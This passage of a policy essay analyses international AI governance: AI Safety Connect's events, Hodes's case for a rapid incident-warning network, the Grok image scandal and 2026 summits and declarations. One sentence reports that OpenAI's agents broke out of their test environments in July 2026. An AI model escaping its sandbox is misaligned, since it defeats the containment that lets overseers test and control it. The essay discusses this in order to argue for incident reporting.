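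The other panellists focused more on what smaller countries can do. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI policy to setting the distance between aircraft at takeoff. Regulators need tests and simulations to find a safe distance, and airlines need countries to choose compatible distances. She wanted better testing tools within a year. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said standards have little effect unless an agency can enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank urged developing countries to budget for safety when they design a system, and to learn from companies that attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

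### The fourth edition and the red lines deadline

Miailhe closed the panel by saying that AISC hoped to hold its fourth edition at the 2026 General Assembly. The press covered both the New York and New Delhi editions, but no public report of a September 2026 edition is readily available. The organisers may have held it privately, postponed it or dropped it.

The UN's main bodies discussed AI safety that month in any case. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, held on 23 September. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position.

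The red lines campaign has found support from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in July named red lines as one of four priorities at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

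On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the most detailed agreement so far, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). France, Britain, Canada and Japan were among the governments, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers activity inside the companies, where Tallinn sees the greatest danger. But the declaration sets no red lines, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

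As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, no international agreement of the kind it asked for exists. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that target, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the deadline.

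## Hodes's argument for international coordination

Hodes made his fullest case for coordination in *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, published in Just Security in early 2026. The site's author page for Hodes lists one article, with the same illustration as this one. The text uses "we", so he may have had a co-author. A nearly identical article ran in Geopolitical Monitor shortly before the New Delhi summit, describing the problem and listing some voluntary efforts to solve it. The Just Security version came out after the summit and added a plan for governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

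Companies offer AI systems worldwide, but each regulator has power only within its own jurisdiction. Hodes argues that no single company or country can therefore contain the risks, as AI Safety Connect's 2025 press release in Electronics Media also stated. Where rules differ, a company can do the minimum that each country requires, which leaves people in the most permissive countries with the least protection. Competition also puts pressure on executives to release products quickly, even when they would prefer to be cautious. Hodes concludes that governments, companies and civil society need trusted channels before a crisis, and he expects harder cases than Grok. He cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which found that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse.

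In September 2025 Hodes went further, claiming that "AI safety is no longer a technical issue—it is a diplomatic one." He wanted countries to cooperate on it as they have on nuclear security and climate change. The line works as a pitch to diplomats, but AI safety is still a technical problem too. Hodes himself writes in Just Security that no credible mechanism exists to verify what companies claim about their models' capabilities, training or safety measures. Diplomats cannot base a treaty on verification methods that engineers have not yet developed. According to Digital Watch, Stuart Russell gave a more careful account at AISC's ministerial panel in New Delhi, saying that engineers have to work out how to build safe systems and governments have to make sure that companies build only those.

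The nuclear and climate models also imply different approaches. Nuclear inspectors check physical material that is scarce and hard to make, whereas a developer can copy an AI model in minutes. Climate talks have included nearly every country since the 1990s, yet global emissions kept rising for most of that time. Hodes mainly draws on the nuclear case. He likes the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman raised in New Delhi, but thinks the world cannot wait through the "decade-long" ratification that created the original. The IAEA in fact took less than four years to create, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its statute taking effect in July 1957. Inspections took longer to spread, since most followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

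### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would "undress" people in photographs they uploaded. Grok was soon producing thousands of sexualised images an hour, including images of children. Hodes lists the official responses:

| Place | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Banned Grok |
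| Britain | Sped up enforcement of its Online Safety Act; the media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices |
| India | Demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | Chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action |
| European Union | The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok; 57 members of parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools |
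| United States | California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter; senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores |

xAI at first answered press questions only with the words "legacy media lies", as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. On 14 January 2026 X announced new limits. Hodes describes them as compliance only "in jurisdictions where it is illegal", and takes this as proof that the company would do the minimum, country by country.

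X announced two rules in the statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. One blocked the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and it applied to all users. The other applied country by country and covered the generation of new images of that kind. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes the editing block as worldwide. Within weeks, and without any international standard, separate national threats had led X to promise a worldwide block on the feature that had caused most of the outrage.

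The next morning, Kurtenbach's colleagues at the Associated Press found that, despite the promise, free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's website and app. A free account in California also generated pictures of people in bikinis, although xAI had said that only paying subscribers could create images and California had just opened an investigation. A shared international standard would have been no more reliable than the promise unless somebody tested whether xAI obeyed it.

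Hodes calls Grok an easy case because no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression. This is true of the images of children, but xAI's selective compliance concerned images of real people in bikinis and underwear, for which the rule varied by country. National laws on such images of adults differ.

His diagnosis of "a clear failure of infrastructure rather than political will" is also doubtful. Regulators had warning, since the images were public and, by his own account, major jurisdictions responded within days. The US federal government has the most power over xAI, yet the American actions on his list came from a state official and individual senators. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out that under federal guidance, agencies are supposed to reassess AI systems that present serious risks, and called Grok a real-world test of that guidance. The federal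 government could have applied it without the agreement of any other country.

The Grok case does support a more limited version of Hodes's argument. Many authorities investigated Grok separately, when they could have shared evidence and set a common deadline. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in mid-October, nine months after opening it. People in countries without a suitable law had to rely on whatever xAI chose to do.

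The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes nearly the opposite view of such patchworks. It treats incompatible national rules as unavoidable and predicts that the companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. The Grok case gives this some support, because pressure from several directions moved xAI faster than a negotiation would have. But Hodes is worried about precisely those companies that are good at navigating different rules.

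### The rapid response network

Hodes proposes a standing Rapid Response Network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Members in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. Major economies would also sign notification agreements modelled on nuclear hotlines. When a regulator in one country reported a systemic harm, regulators in the other signatory countries would have a legal duty to respond as far as their own laws allow, and the agreements would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage.

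Police already have something similar in the 24/7 network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. As Hodes notes, it serves only states that joined the convention, and only for particular law-enforcement purposes. He thinks governments could activate his notification agreements within months because they need no new treaty body. That seems optimistic, because a legal duty to act on another country's warning needs some kind of binding agreement, even if no new organisation runs it.

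Safety institutes may also be the wrong members for such a network. The bodies in Hodes's list of responses to Grok were regulators, prosecutors, legislators and governments, which have legal or political powers that most safety institutes lack. None was a national AI safety institute. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds the same problem in the United States and China, where the officials who best understand how to test models often have no power to regulate them or access to top leaders. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". A network of institutes could pass on a warning within a day and then wait weeks for someone with authority to act.

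The plan also has a gap in reporting, because it requires governments to share what they know but does not require companies to tell governments. Hodes complains that AI companies lack standard protocols for reporting serious incidents, so problems stay hidden until they become scandals. His network would not fix this by itself. OpenAI's agents breaking out of their test environments in July 2026 is a better example for him than Grok, because that failure started inside a company and quick notice could have helped outsiders protect themselves. That notice would still have depended on OpenAI reporting the failure, so Hodes's plan also needs the reporting system that Mathias Cormann of the OECD described in New Delhi.

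Over the longer term, Hodes wants countries to use the OECD's AI principles as a basis for recognising each other's safety assessments. He expects this to stop companies from exploiting permissive jurisdictions, but it would work only if the assessments were about equally strict. Otherwise a company could seek approval from the most lenient assessor and use it in the other countries.

### The New Delhi commitments and three requests to industry

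Hodes also wants more from companies. On 19 February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, unveiled the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which global frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam joined. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to inform policy on matters such as jobs and productivity. They also promised to strengthen tests of how well AI works in different languages and contexts.

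Hours later, at AISC's industry evening, Hodes welcomed the commitments but said they "do not yet address the hard questions", Lokmat Times reported. He wanted to know how companies make safety decisions, how they assess risks before release, and how anyone holds them accountable when something goes wrong.

The comparison with earlier promises supports Hodes. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the New Delhi text a retreat from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The companies had agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. However, IAPS adds that several signatories never published the safety frameworks they had pledged. Hodes asked the right questions, but companies had already answered some of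 them on paper in Seoul and did not reliably follow through.

This weakens one of his precedents, the voluntary White House commitments. In both versions of the Grok article, he praises sixteen companies for signing them in 2023. Only seven signed that July, according to Neuron Makers' *The Year of Governance*. Eight more joined in September, and Apple brought the total to sixteen in 2024. Hodes notes in Just Security that xAI was not among them. But xAI signed the Seoul commitments, which also began with sixteen signatories. Those dealt with severe risks and may not have covered Grok's images. Still, xAI's record gives little reason to think that signing another voluntary commitment would have changed its behaviour.

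Hodes and Miailhe ended the evening with three requests. They asked companies to develop a shared language on safety, internally and with each other, which echoes the SAFE project's call for a common vocabulary. They also asked companies to treat governments, including middle powers, as "co-authors" of standards, and to bring a commitment, a pilot project or a metric to the next conversation. A metric would be the most useful of these options because outsiders could check it. However, the release includes no deadline or explanation of how anyone would learn which companies had complied.

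### Talk shops, Washington and the middle powers

Critics often dismiss international forums as talk shops where diplomats are polite to each other while real power lies elsewhere. Hodes answers that dialogue alone does not solve problems, but he argues that without trusted channels the world will keep watching harms unfold with no effective way to respond together. This is a good argument for having such channels, but it does not establish that conferences create them.

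Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more pessimistic. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, private investment far exceeds what states can spend, and even allies disagree about basic facts. Chatham House argues that better-designed summits cannot resolve this, and that rapid progress may become possible only when governments can no longer tolerate the consequences of inaction. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to coordinate afterwards. Hodes would presumably accept this advice, since he also wants channels in place before a crisis. But if Chatham House is right, AISC's meetings should be judged more by whether people use the contacts and plans in an emergency than by agreements signed beforehand.

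Cold War history offers some encouragement. The Pugwash conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together from 1957, and historians credit them with helping to persuade Soviet officials that missile defences could make an arms race worse. The two countries limited such defences by treaty in 1972. Several of the scientists advised their governments, and both governments had their own reasons to want a deal. AISC's mixed guest lists help it gain access to governments, but do less to make those governments, particularly in Washington and Beijing, want a deal.

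Dialogue among experts has had a clearer result in research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Hodes as a contributor, along with people from Alibaba, a Chinese state research academy, India's technology ministry and the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Agreeing on what to research is much easier than agreeing on limits to development, because rivals can do it without giving up any advantage. It is also unclear from the long list of contributors what Hodes or AISC's Singapore workshop added.

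The US government objects to global governance of AI in principle. At the UN in September 2025, the week of AISC's New York event, Michael Kratsios of the White House rejected all attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI and argued that countries should keep their independence and sovereignty. Hodes does not answer this objection in his article, though he addresses another American one, that free speech protections make content hard to regulate. His plan still partly meets the objection to global governance, because notification agreements would create no central authority and each country would respond under its own laws.

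American behaviour since then suggests that the objection has limits. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States signed the Delhi Declaration, with 91 countries and international organisations, a year after it declined to sign the Paris statement. The declaration was easy to sign because it did not mention frontier AI. The narrow US-China agreement on AI incidents is better evidence for Hodes and is close to what he proposed in February, although no public evidence connects it to his article. An IAEA for AI, however, would need the kind of international authority that Kratsios rejects.

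Middle powers have less say over frontier AI than Hodes's references to co-authorship suggest. Chatham House describes them as struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity. Singapore's Josephine Teo acknowledged on the New Delhi panel that small states cannot dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere. Jaan Tallinn says investors also have little influence, because frontier companies can easily raise the money from others.

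Middle powers do control access to their own markets. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, and X announced its restrictions within days. On the same panel, Eileen Donahoe argued that such countries could also pool their resources and try out new kinds of regulation. Malaysia has begun to do this through an AI safety network for Southeast Asia, which started during its 2025 chairmanship of the regional bloc ASEAN. But a ban affects a product that people already use, and gives a country no direct control over a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. Hodes does not address this difficulty in either version of the Grok article.

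### Coordination at the end of 2026

By July, Hodes was putting more emphasis on politics. In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided* (2026), an essay that Olin Thakur shared on a web forum, he asks whether the growing number of summits and declarations is building anything durable, or whether geopolitical rivalry is "quietly hollowing it out". The introduction names two other threats, ungoverned AI agents and structural failures of coordination. This diagnosis is less hopeful than the one he drew from Grok in February, when he blamed missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will, because infrastructure is easier to build than agreement between rivals.

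Two events that month fit the essay's concerns. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which gave countries a common forum. In Shanghai, China gathered 29 countries to establish a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, aimed at the Global South. The United States already had a coalition, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) says that neither grouping is a settled bloc yet, but that Washington has reportedly warned countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement against belonging to both. If it enforces that warning, middle powers will find it harder to act as go-betweens. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) titled their discussion of the season's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

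*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks even as they split over technology and standards. If so, the limited warning agreements in Hodes's plan would be easier to achieve than the mutual acceptance of safety assessments he hopes for, which requires shared standards.

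The newest proposal came from British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who called on countries on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris declaration earlier in November 2026. Disclosure of incidents is the part closest to Hodes's plan, and probably the easiest for the United States to accept, given its agreement with China. Independent checks on American companies would be much harder to negotiate.
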